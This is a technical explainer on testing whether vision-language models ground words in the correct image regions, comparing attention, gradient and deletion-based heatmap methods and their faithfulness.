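# Verifying that vision-language models ground words in the right image regions

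## What it means for a model to ground a word in an image region

A vision-language model takes images and text together and returns either text or a score for how well the two match. It grounds a word in its input or output when its use of that word depends on the image region the word describes. A correct sentence about an image is weak evidence of grounding, because a model can produce one without relying on that region. For example, when asked "Is there a tennis racket?" about a photograph of a tennis player, a model may reply "yes" because of the pixels that show the racket, because the photograph shows a court, or because most such questions in its training data had "yes" as their answer.

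### From pixels to image tokens

Most current models first cut the image into small square patches, a method that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) established with the Vision Transformer. An image of H × W pixels, cut into patches of P × P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. A learned linear map turns the colour values of each patch into a vector of fixed length, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. Layers of self-attention then update each patch vector with a weighted mixture of all the others.

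Models often compress the encoded image before combining it with text. According to the 2026 paper *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. Averaging shrinks the grid to 16 × 16, so the language model receives 256 image tokens, the vectors that represent pieces of the image. Each token covers a square of 56 × 56 pixels. If a distant player's racket and part of the player's arm fit inside one square, as they can, no heatmap over these tokens can separate the two.

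Self-attention adds a subtler difficulty because it moves information between positions, so a token's content may not come only from the region where it sits. The vector at the racket's position can hold information about the court, and vice versa. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) give this warning about their own experiments, which swap the tokens inside an object's bounding box.

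Older systems worked with objects instead of patches. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains that an object detector first proposed regions, and the model then received one vector for each. Several tests of grounding date from that period, when an experimenter could remove an object such as a racket from the input by deleting a single vector.

### Three ways to join image and text

The simplest design keeps image and text apart until the last step. CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, is the best-known contrastive model. One encoder turns the whole image into a single vector and another turns the whole text into a vector of the same length. The output is their cosine similarity, which for vectors of length one is a dot product:

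s = g(a) · h(b)

where a is the image, b the text, and g and h the two encoders. The training data were 400 million image-caption pairs. For each batch of N pairs, training raised the similarity of the N true pairs and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, found that too slow, and settled for predicting which caption as a whole belongs to which image. That shortcut has a cost for grounding. Nothing in the objective ties "racket" to the racket, and a caption about tennis can match a photograph on the strength of the court.

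CLIP cannot generate an answer to the racket question, so a user instead compares its scores for two captions, such as "a photo with a tennis racket" and "a photo without a tennis racket". SigLIP, from *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), keeps the two encoders but changes the training loss. SigLIP 2 adds captioning and self-supervised objectives, and Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report significant gains on tasks that require localization. Many generative models also use an image encoder from one of these models.

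A generative model writes text token by token, and its language model needs access to the image while it writes. Cross-attention provides this through extra layers. Each text position produces a query vector q, and each image position j produces a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The text position then receives the sum of wⱼvⱼ, with weights

wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025), in *CASA*, credit the model Flamingo with making this design popular. In the version they study, the result is an addition to what the text position gathers from other text, and the image vectors themselves stay unchanged from layer to layer. The weights over the image sum to one whether or not the image has any effect on the word, so a heatmap of them can show a bright region in either case.

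LLaVA and the Qwen-VL series use the design that Böhle and colleagues call dominant today, which has no separate layers for the image. A vision encoder produces patch vectors, and a small connecting network converts them to the width of the language model. The vectors then enter the context like the embeddings of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes for Qwen2.5-VL. Text and image positions therefore compete for the same attention weights. Information about the racket can move into the vectors of the question's words in an early layer and reach the answer from there, which makes its path harder to follow.

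Some differences between models in the family affect what an investigator can measure. Qwen (2025), the team that builds the series, reports that Qwen3-VL's connecting network merges each 2 × 2 block of features into one token, and that further image features enter at the first three layers of the language model. The newer Qwen3.5 also inserts image tokens into the text stream, but *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) reports that it has three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. Linear attention does not compute the usual table of weights from each word to each patch, so three out of four layers have no such table to plot.

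### Four questions about one answer

Researchers use "grounding" for several properties, sometimes within one definition. *Sentence Attention Blocks for Answer Grounding* (2023) defines answer grounding as detecting the pixels that can provide evidence for an answer, then restates it as returning the regions used to arrive at that answer. These are different properties. If the question is whether an image contains a racket, the racket's pixels are evidence for "yes" whether or not the model used them.

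Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a tennis court holding a racket. We can ask whether the model's reply is correct, whether it depends on the image at all, whether it depends on the region that shows the racket, and whether the model can draw a box around the racket on request. The answers differ for the four invented models below.

| Behaviour of the model | Correct reply? | Depends on the image? | Depends on the racket's region? | Can box the racket? |
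|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies "yes" to every "Is there a ...?" question | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Replies "yes" whenever the image shows a court | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistakes the racket for a badminton racket and replies "no" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replies "yes" because of the racket, but never learned to output coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If a model's answer depends on the racket's region, it also depends on the image. No other answer in the table can be inferred from the rest. Accuracy reveals the court-detecting model only if the test set includes empty courts, and it reveals the model that always agrees only if the correct answer to some questions is "no". The ability to draw boxes around objects doesn't show that a model grounds its answers either. Qwen3-VL can locate objects because its training included tasks that require locations, but a model can learn that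 skill and still base its yes-or-no answers on something other than the object's region.

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, turned dependence on the right region into a test for visual question answering (VQA). They ran each model on a question three times: with all detected objects in the image, with only the relevant ones, and with only the irrelevant ones. A reply counts as well grounded if

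A(all) = A(relevant) and A(all) ≠ A(irrelevant).

In the racket example, the model must reply "yes" when shown either the full image or the racket alone, and reply differently when the racket is removed. Both conditions are necessary. A model that always replies "yes" meets the first without using the image, but fails the second.

A model can answer many questions correctly while grounding few of its answers well. On GQA, a large set of questions with annotations of the relevant objects, the model OSCAR+ answered about 70% of questions correctly, but only 26% of its answers were well grounded. Among its correct answers, the share was about 29%. VLR, a symbolic system designed to put grounding before accuracy, grounded 36% of its answers well but was only 57% accurate. An earlier study, *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020), examined two training methods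 meant to improve grounding and found that just 30% and 20% of their correct answers were properly grounded. All these systems predate today's generative models, so the percentages don't describe current performance, but the gap between accuracy and grounding is still the reason to test grounding separately.

*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024) lists the eight combinations of sound or unsound reasoning, good or bad grounding, and right or wrong answer. It argues that without shortcuts, a model needs both sound reasoning and good grounding to answer correctly. On this view, a right answer with bad grounding is a sign that the model used a shortcut.

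The test by Reich and colleagues requires complete annotations, a weakness they point out themselves. If a question is about the colour of a football player's jersey and the annotation marks only one player, teammates in the same jersey stay in the "irrelevant" image. A second racket on a bench would cause the same problem here, because a model that correctly kept answering "yes" would fail the test.

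### Plausible heatmaps and faithful ones

Many investigators start from a heatmap, which scores each image region by its importance to an output. A heatmap can be good in two unrelated ways, called plausibility and faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) take these terms from earlier work and urge researchers to evaluate the two properties separately. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, which for a heatmap means how well it matches the region a person would mark. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, which for a heatmap means how well it matches the regions that drive the output.

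Suppose the court-detecting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 on the full photograph, 0.89 with a grey patch over the racket, and 0.35 with the court hidden and the racket visible. A heatmap that highlights the racket is plausible but unfaithful, because hiding the racket barely changes the model's output. One that highlights the white lines of the court is faithful, though most viewers would take it for a malfunction. If hiding the racket had sharply lowered the probability, the racket heatmap would have been both plausible and faithful.

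The mistake matters when someone acts on the map. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation, and they suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since it simplifies the process it describes. They call for measuring the degree to which explanations are faithful for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

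Faithfulness is hard to measure, even as a matter of degree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem because researchers assess it through proxies that rest on different assumptions. Reich and colleagues used different methods to rank the objects in GQA images by their importance to a single model. On questions that had passed their grounding test, the ranking by attention weights matched the annotated objects at 60.9%, compared with 29.8% for leaving out one object at a time and 10.4% for the gradient-based method GradCAM. These rankings differ so much that they probably can't all be faithful to the model.

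### Why human boxes cannot settle the matter

Checking a heatmap against human annotations is easy because datasets with labeled regions already exist. Flickr30k Entities links noun phrases in photo captions to boxes around the objects they mention. RefCOCO pairs photographs with expressions that single out one object among several, such as "the racket on the left", and marks that object's region. Both datasets record what people mean by the words, so they are suitable for measuring plausibility and for testing whether a model can locate things.

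Scores that compare a heatmap with an object's box cannot show which part of the image a model used. If the heatmap for "racket" misses the racket's box, either the model does not reason as people do or the heatmap is unfaithful to the model, as Pârcălăbescu (2024) notes in *Measuring the Contributions of Vision and Text Modalities in Multimodal Transformers*. A hit is just as ambiguous, because the model may have used the racket, or the heatmap method may favour conspicuous objects whatever the model does. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) raise this second risk about all scores based on boxes.

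Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation method has to work for wrong answers too, and that human labels only show what the model should have done. For example, when a model correctly answers "no" when asked whether a photograph of a kitchen contains a racket, there is no racket to draw a box around, even though something led the model to that answer.

The problem gets worse when the boxes are used in training. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model when its heatmap overlaps with human-drawn boxes, and reports more faithful reasoning as a result. The reasoning may well be more faithful, but overlap can no longer serve as evidence of this, because the model could learn to produce better-looking heatmaps without changing what drives its answers. Checking whether the reasoning has improved requires a test that does not score overlap.

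### Changing the image and watching the answer

An intervention avoids asking what a sensible model would use. The experimenter changes part of the input and records what the output does. The commonest version is the deletion test. Let f(I, T) be the model's confidence in its answer for image I and text T, and let R be the region that a heatmap ranks highest. The effect of hiding R is

f(I, T) − f(I without R, T)

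and the experimenter compares it with the average effect of hiding random regions of the same size. The comparison matters because any grey patch makes a photograph look odd and may lower confidence for that reason alone. If hiding R does no more than hiding random regions, the test has given no support to the heatmap.

Human-drawn boxes can legitimately be used to choose which objects to remove, as Reich and colleagues did before basing their result on the model's replies. An experimenter can also edit the image instead of hiding parts of it. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) uses a generative model to paint out the visual details that a model names in its own explanation, then checks whether the answer changes.

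Interventions show what a model depends on better than boxes do, but their results still need interpretation. Deletion tests rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently, and parts of an image and a question often do not. The racket question comes from an example by Ky and colleagues in which deletion guided by the human box barely changed the model's confidence, which they attributed to redundancy between image and text. Such a result could mean that the model did not need the racket, or that the test could not detect that it did.

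A positive control, meaning a model or case known to be grounded, helps decide between the two because a working test must give a positive result on it. An experiment by Du and colleagues comes close to providing one, though that was not its purpose. They took 64 photographs and recoloured two objects in each, one at a time, from red to blue. They gave the model the features of the recoloured version only at the positions of the edited object, and asked about the colour of that object and of the unchanged one. In the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL, between 65% and 74% of the answers about the edited object changed to "blue". Of the 128 answers about the unchanged object, at most four changed in any condition.

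So these models' colour answers depend on the tokens at the right place, and a test that found no dependence in the same cases would be wrong. The control is imperfect, though, because a quarter or more of the answers did not follow the edit, and the swapped tokens may carry information from outside the box. Colour is also a favourable case, since the wording of the question rarely reveals the answer.

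The same experiment shows how an intervention can miss existing grounding. Like Qwen3-VL, the original DeepStack model receives image features both at its input and at deeper layers. Du and colleagues found that inserting the recoloured object only at the input changed 5% of the answers about it, while inserting it only at the deeper layers changed 63%. An auditor who tested only the input would probably have concluded that the model ignored the object.

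## Heatmaps from attention and gradients

A deletion test starts from a heatmap, and different heatmap methods measure different things. Some use attention weights, which record how strongly one position in the model draws on information from another. Others compute gradients, which measure how much an output score would change if a value inside the model changed slightly. Most also involve choices, such as which layers to include, that the finished map doesn't show.

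### From attention weights to a map

Some generative models hold image tokens and text in one sequence. When an investigator asks such a model whether a photograph contains a racket, each attention head in every layer computes weights from each text position to the positions before it. To make a heatmap, the investigator picks one text position, arranges its weights on the image tokens in the same grid as the patches, and stretches the grid over the photograph.

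The weights follow the same softmax formula as in cross-attention, but the denominator now includes text positions too. The weights on the image therefore sum to less than one, and investigators usually rescale them:

rⱼ = aⱼ / Σᵢ aᵢ

where aⱼ is the weight on image token j and the sum runs over all image tokens. Rescaling makes patches easy to compare but hides how little the text position may have read from the image. If the whole image receives 2% of the weight and the racket's patch gets half of that, the patch looks just as bright as if the image had received 90%.

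Researchers disagree about which text position to use. *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of the input text, which can draw on the whole sentence because information flows forward. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) averages over all tokens of the question. *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs* (Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha, 2026) makes a separate map for each token of the answer. Separate maps are the natural choice for investigating why a model wrote "racket" in a caption, but they help less when the answer is just "yes".

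One text position still yields many maps. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so there are 1,024 of them. The usual first step is to average over the H heads of a layer:

a⁽ˡ⁾ = (1/H) Σₕ a⁽ˡ,ʰ⁾

Hutchinson and colleagues then combine all layers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, keep only the 10% of layers that best match human annotations. Choosing these layers requires about 100 images on which people have marked the evidence for an answer. They score each layer by the probability that a random evidence patch receives more attention than a random patch elsewhere (AUROC or AUC, where chance is 0.5). This is a sensible way to find relevant regions, but it selects layers for their agreement with people, so later agreement with people on similar images is poor evidence of faithfulness.

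Liu and colleagues then clean the map. If a patch scores more than ten times as high as every neighbour, they replace its score with the neighbours' average, and they blur the result. They do this because bright isolated patches, which matter a great deal for interpreting attention, often appear far from the evidence.

### Following attention through the layers

An attention map from a single layer misses information that reached the answer indirectly. Suppose that in layer 1 the word "racket" in the question attends to the racket's image patch with weight 0.6, and in layer 2 the answer position attends to that word with weight 0.5 but gives the patch no weight. The layer-2 map shows no attention on the racket, although the racket's pixels may well have influenced the answer.

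Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020, handles such paths by multiplying the weights of successive layers. Let A⁽ˡ⁾ be the table of head-averaged weights in layer l. Because each layer adds what it reads to what a position already held, rollout mixes the table with the identity matrix I:

Â⁽ˡ⁾ = ½(A⁽ˡ⁾ + I)

R = Â⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · Â⁽²⁾ · Â⁽¹⁾

The map is the answer position's row in R. In the two-layer example, the path through the word contributes (½ × 0.5) × (½ × 0.6) = 0.075 to the racket's patch, so the racket now appears in the map.

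Rollout needs the attention weights of every layer but no gradients. It treats all heads as equally important and ignores the value vectors, which carry the information that attention moves between positions. It also ignores the output, so it produces the same map whether the score being explained is for "yes" or "no".

### Bringing in the answer

Gradients tie the map to a particular output. The best-known method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues published in 2017 for image classifiers. Let y be the score of the answer "yes" before the softmax, and let Fₖⱼ be the value of feature k at patch j in some chosen layer. Grad-CAM first computes how much each feature matters on average across the N patches, then adds up the features that each patch contains:

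αₖ = (1/N) Σⱼ ∂y/∂Fₖⱼ

mapⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖFₖⱼ)

A patch is bright if it contains features that tend to raise the score. Each feature's importance is averaged over the whole image, so a feature that matters in only one place loses most of its weight. The choice of layer also matters, because in later layers a patch's vector contains more information from other parts of the image.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) combined gradients with attention. Their method, which I will not abbreviate further than gradient-weighted relevance, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over heads:

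Ā = meanₕ max(0, ∂y/∂A ⊙ A)

where ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. Starting from R = I, it updates R ← R + ĀR at each layer, and adds further tables for models with separate cross-attention.

The gradient supplies something that the weight lacks. A text position i receives oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value vector at position j, so the gradient for one weight is

∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = (∂y/∂oᵢ) · vⱼ

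If vⱼ is almost zero, the product of the attention weight and its gradient is also almost zero, however large the weight. Gradient weighting therefore dims patches that get a large attention weight but contribute little to the text position's output.

Gradients describe only the effect of tiny changes, so they can understate how much a feature matters. For example, a model's probability of "yes" might be σ(8x), where σ is the logistic function and x is the strength of the racket's features. At x = 1, the probability is 0.9997 and the gradient is only 0.003, but removing the racket entirely (x = 0) would lower the probability to 0.5. Using the score before the softmax avoids saturation at the output, but the model's inner layers can also saturate.

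Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, use a different target. They argue that attention maps require a hand-picked choice of heads and layers for each model, and may reflect how the model moves information around more than what drives its output. Their map starts from the entropy of the distribution over the next token,

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

which is high when the model is uncertain. They compute the gradient of H with respect to each image token as it enters the language model, and the length of that gradient is the patch's score. In one of their examples, an attention-based map picked out the wrong part of a table and the model answered 6. The entropy map picked out the right row, and with a close-up of it the model gave the correct answer, 696.

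Adding such close-ups raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL from 73.3% to 86.9% on V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in large photographs. On GQA, where questions concern the scene more broadly, accuracy fell from 61.0% to 59.5%. The V* result shows that the map finds useful regions, but not that the model relied on them for its original answer. It may have gotten many questions wrong because it did not rely on them. The map also discards the sign of the gradient, so a bright patch may either support the answer or count against it.

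### Relevance propagation and token activation

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the answer's score backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share, called its relevance, to the units below it in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit's value of 6 came from inputs contributing 4 and 2, and the unit has relevance 3, the inputs receive 2 and 1. Apart from small corrections, the total stays constant from layer to layer, so a patch's final number, which can be negative, is its share of the answer's score.

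Attention complicates this because it multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds rules for the softmax and for such products. By convention, it splits a product's relevance equally between the two factors, so half goes to the weights, which determine how much attention a position receives, and half to the values, which carry that position's content. An investigator needs access to the whole network and a suitable rule for every kind of layer.

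The token activation map, or TAM, works from the other end. A language model scores a candidate word by taking the dot product of its final hidden state with a vector u for that word. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) applies the same vector to the final hidden states at the image positions:

mⱼ = hⱼ · u

The map for "racket" thus shows which patch vectors most resemble the output "racket". Earlier words can affect these maps, so TAM estimates and removes their influence. In an unadjusted activation map, "with" and a full stop had stronger activations than the objects in the picture, and TAM reduced those activations considerably.

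The paper takes this as a sign that TAM comes closer to human understanding, which concerns plausibility. Faithfulness is harder to claim, because no text position receives the image positions' vectors after the last layer. A bright patch in a TAM map means that the patch's vector contained information pointing to "racket", but the answer position may or may not have used that information in an earlier layer.

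| Map | What the number for a patch measures | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | How strongly a text position reads the patch | Attention weights |
| Rollout | Combined attention along all paths to the patch | Attention weights from every layer |
| Grad-CAM | Presence of features that raise the answer's score | Features and gradients at one layer |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | Attention along paths that raise the answer's score | Attention weights and their gradients in every layer |
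| Entropy gradient | Sensitivity of the model's uncertainty to the patch | Gradients at the image tokens |
| AttnLRP | The patch's share of the answer's score | All internal values and a rule for each layer type |
| TAM | Match between the patch's final vector and a word | Final hidden states and the output layer |

All seven require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model through an interface do not normally give. *AnswerMap* (2026) proposes a map that needs only output probabilities. It cuts the image into horizontal and vertical bands, shows the model one band at a time, and asks whether the object is there. Multiplying the probabilities of "yes" for a horizontal and a vertical band gives a score for the cell where they cross. The method runs on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, but it measures whether the model can recognise the object from a single band rather than what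 the model relied on when it saw the whole image.

### Patches that attract attention whatever the question

In attention heatmaps from LLaVA-1.5-7B, some image patches are bright for almost every word. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the model gave high attention to the same irrelevant patches whether the word was "knife" or "cup", and that most of these patches lay in the background. Language models similarly give large attention weights to text tokens with little meaning, such as commas or the marker that opens a sequence. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

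The image sinks could be recognised by enormous values in a few coordinates of their hidden states, the same coordinates as in the text sinks of the underlying language model. Kang and colleagues classed a token as a sink if one of these coordinates was at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. They then blocked text positions from attending to the sinks, and the model performed about as well as before. Blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop, so many of the brightest spots on the attention map mattered less to performance than patches chosen at random.

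Zhang and colleagues looked for sinks in ten newer models. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box around the object in question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. In seven of the ten models, sinks held 24% to 81% of the attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four sinks per image, which together held 66% of that attention.

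Sinks come mostly from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B use the same vision encoder with different language models, and their sinks held 2% and 24% of the image attention, respectively. The very large coordinates that Kang and colleagues used to identify sinks did not identify them reliably across model families. However, all sinks had key vectors that pointed in the same direction as the key of the main text sink. That direction attracts attention from every query, regardless of content. When Zhang and colleagues gave the text sink's key to eight random image tokens, those tokens received 91% to 97% of the attention on the image.

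The researchers then removed this component from the sinks' keys and left everything else alone. The map changed far more than the answers did:

| Model | Sinks' share of image attention | Brightest patch on the target, before and after the edit | Accuracy on V*, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
| Pixtral-12B | 76% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |
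| Gemma-4-12B | 63% | 1% → 0% | 68% → 65% |

In the first three models, the attention that the image sinks lost went back to the text sink. The target received no more attention than before and became the brightest patch only because the sinks were no longer brighter. These sinks had little effect on answers because their value vectors were small. In the models that had sinks and used ordinary full attention, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the image attention at the layer studied but supplied only 3% to 16% of the attention output.

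In most of Gemma-4's layers, by contrast, a token can attend only to a limited window of preceding tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it. Image tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size, and they dominate what those layers pass on. The edit failed to clean up Gemma-4's map and changed its output probabilities much more than in the other models. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new model's sinks are harmless clutter without testing it.

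*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) examined 1,800 image-question pairs with four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, and found disproportionately high attention along the border of the image. A racket near the edge might therefore look important in a heatmap merely because of its position. Comparing the brightness of that patch with its brightness under unrelated questions would help reveal this.

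Such effects can make a raw map worse than chance at locating an object. *AnswerMap* compared attention in Qwen3-VL-4B with the point the model gave when asked to locate something. Even in the best of the model's 36 layers, the AUC was 0.38, below the 0.5 expected by chance. *AnswerMap* promotes a rival method, but the sink experiments give a good reason to believe the result. Zhang and colleagues used attention to choose a region of V* images for a close-up. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the target 78% of the time using the raw map and 10% of the time using the cleaned one.

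### A few heads that find objects

Averaging attention maps over heads can hide good maps among poor ones. Kang and colleagues found that the average map of LLaVA-1.5-7B was mostly noise, while a handful of heads, which they call localisation heads, consistently highlighted the object that the text described.

Their procedure for finding the heads uses no human boxes. They ran each model on 1,000 image-text pairs from RefCOCO and kept heads that gave enough of their total attention to the image, at least 24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Among those, they looked for compact maps. They marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped adjacent marked patches into clusters, and computed the spatial entropy

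H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the fraction of marked patches in cluster C. Ten patches in a single cluster give an entropy of 0, and five clusters of two give 1.61. For each pair, the researchers noted the ten heads with the lowest entropy. The heads that made this list most often were the localisation heads.

Heads that appeared on the list more often also overlapped more with the human-drawn outline of the object, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. The heads were chosen without using the outlines, so the correlation reflects the models rather than the selection method. Adding up the maps of just three heads in LLaVA-1.5-13B produced an acceptable box for 87.2% of the descriptions in RefCOCO's validation set, compared with 87.8% for Shikra-13B, which was specially trained for the task.

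Choosing the three heads separately for each image, by the same two criteria, reduced the score to 67.4%. A compact cluster in one map may be unrelated to the text, and only consistency across many images filters out such accidents. An investigator who searches 1,024 maps for the one that best fits an explanation runs the same risk. An audit should fix its choice of heads using separate data before examining the disputed case.

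Localisation heads seem to affect the model's output, at least when the task is to locate something. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) switched off 20 "visual retrieval heads". In its examples, attention to the described object disappeared and the model drew its box in the wrong place. Before this, the average over all heads in those examples was concentrated on the object, unlike in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so averaging does not always produce a noisy heatmap.

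This still doesn't establish that the same heads govern ordinary answers. The heads also locate objects imperfectly. When asked for the third banana from the right, LLaVA-1.5-13B chose the wrong one, and the map from one of its localisation heads highlighted both the third and the fourth.

### Right region, wrong answer

Liu and colleagues asked whether models give wrong answers because they don't attend to the evidence. They used Visual-CoT, a dataset in which people have marked the region needed for each answer, and compared attention inside and outside that region. In early layers, most attention went to the text. In deeper layers, roughly 16 to 26 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention concentrated on small regions that matched the evidence. This happened even when the answer was wrong, which the researchers call "seeing but not believing". The pattern appeared in several model families.

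Liu and colleagues suggest that language priors sometimes override the image. In one case, a model attended to the right part of a photograph of a Logitech product but wrongly mentioned a "nano receiver", probably because "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in text. They also used the attention map to highlight the evidence in the image before the model answered. This consistently improved accuracy across LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models, which suggests that the models had not fully used the evidence without the highlighting.

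The measurements don't fully support the name, however. Attention to a region shows that the model read vectors from that position, but not what it got from them. The model described earlier, which mistakes a tennis racket for a badminton racket and replies "no", would show the same combination of right region and wrong answer, even though its answer depends entirely on the racket. A model that read the racket's patch and then followed its language prior would produce a similar heatmap. Hiding the racket would distinguish the two cases, because only the first model's answer should change.

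*SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found the same combination in explanations that models write about images. Sometimes the model barely attended to the relevant region and appeared to guess. At other times the map was centred on the correct object, but the text gave it the wrong attribute. If a heatmap highlights the racket, an auditor checking the phrase "a red racket" therefore has some evidence for "racket" but almost none for "red".

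### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers were already debating whether attention explains a text model's predictions before image tokens were common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights in text classifiers agreed only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance. They also constructed very different attention weights for the same input that barely changed the prediction. If two maps highlight different words but are both compatible with the same output, it is hard to see why either should count as the reason for it.

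Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the attention weights separately for each input while holding the rest of the model fixed. A real model computes these weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so arbitrary weights are not a genuine alternative. They also argued that a second explanation does not refute the first unless explanations must be unique. In their own experiments, models did nearly as well on some datasets with equal weights on every word, which makes attention a poor explanation there. On other datasets, the learned weights carried useful information.

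Part of the disagreement is over what "explanation" means. For grounding, the relevant standard is faithfulness, and the experiments on image sinks strengthen the sceptics' case. Zhang and colleagues moved the brightest point of the map while leaving the output nearly the same, and they applied one rule to every image instead of searching for misleading weights case by case. When they forced the freed attention onto the image, attention to the target rose by a factor of up to 2.6, but accuracy did not improve.

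But the sink experiments don't show that all attention is uninformative. The weights that could be moved with little effect belonged mostly to tokens with small value vectors, and a map that took the values into account would have shown those tokens as dim. Other changes to attention do great damage. When Kang and colleagues shifted attention from sinks to the rest of the image in selected heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on GQA rose from 62.0% to 63.5%, but doing so in every head left the model unable to answer. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found that hiding the most-attended 30% of patches reduced accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, even though the sharpness of attention had almost no correlation with correctness.

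The faithfulness of attention may also vary from one input to the next, as Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous*. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary of their findings, often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. For instance, if a player holds one racket and another lies on the bench, a model could attend to both and still answer correctly if either one were removed. A model's average faithfulness score would hide differences between inputs, but an auditor usually wants to know about one particular answer.

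### Attention maps that passed a deletion test

The best result for attention comes from a model with a component built to look things up in the image. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) adds this component, called a "visual grounder", to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. As the model reasons, it writes a premise that it needs to check. The grounder combines the premise with 32 learned query vectors, uses cross-attention to read the image features, and inserts the resulting vectors into the model's reasoning. The cross-attention weights provide the heatmap.

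On V*, the complete model answered 83.8% of questions correctly. Hiding randomly chosen regions lowered accuracy to 77.7%. Hiding the same number of regions with the highest attention lowered it to 36.5%, close to what guessing would achieve on this benchmark.

Reinforcement learning contributed to this success by rewarding the grounder when its attention resembled a map from a separate SigLIP model and the final answer was correct. As with *Saliency-R1*, resemblance to the rewarded map is not evidence of faithfulness. Hiding regions tests the answers directly, though, and the result is convincing evidence that the answers depend on the highlighted regions.

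If hiding the region highlighted by the map ruins the answer, that is stronger evidence that the answer depends on the region than that the information passed through the grounder. The main model still has its own access to the image, and V* questions often concern one small object. Hiding that object should ruin the answer of any model that looks at it, whether or not the information passes through a grounder, so a good object detector might have produced a map that did equally well on this test. This hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to know whether the answer depends on the right region, but it does matter to someone who wants to monitor the grounder's attention as a record of how the model reasons.

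Hutchinson and colleagues used a much simpler map. They averaged a language model's attention over all heads and layers while it answered questions about charts, and a deletion test supported the maps' faithfulness. Charts may suit the method because the answer to a question such as "What was the value in 2020?" often depends on one bar and its label. Photographs have more clues in the surroundings and more background where attention sinks can appear.

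The trained grounder's success does not carry over to the attention inside the model it extends. Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on V*, and before they removed the attention sinks, its most-attended patch never fell on the object in question.

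## Tracing a contrastive model's score to word and region pairs

A contrastive model such as CLIP gives an image and a caption a single score, the dot product of their vectors, though the caption often names several objects. To check whether the model grounds "dog" in the dog, an investigator has to know how much each pair of word and image region contributed to the score. Researchers call attribution to single patches or words first-order, and attribution to pairs second-order.

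### Two bindings, one heatmap

Suppose a photograph has two patches, one with a dog and one with a ball, and the caption has only the words "dog" and "ball". One model matches each word to its own object, while another matches "dog" to the ball and "ball" to the dog.

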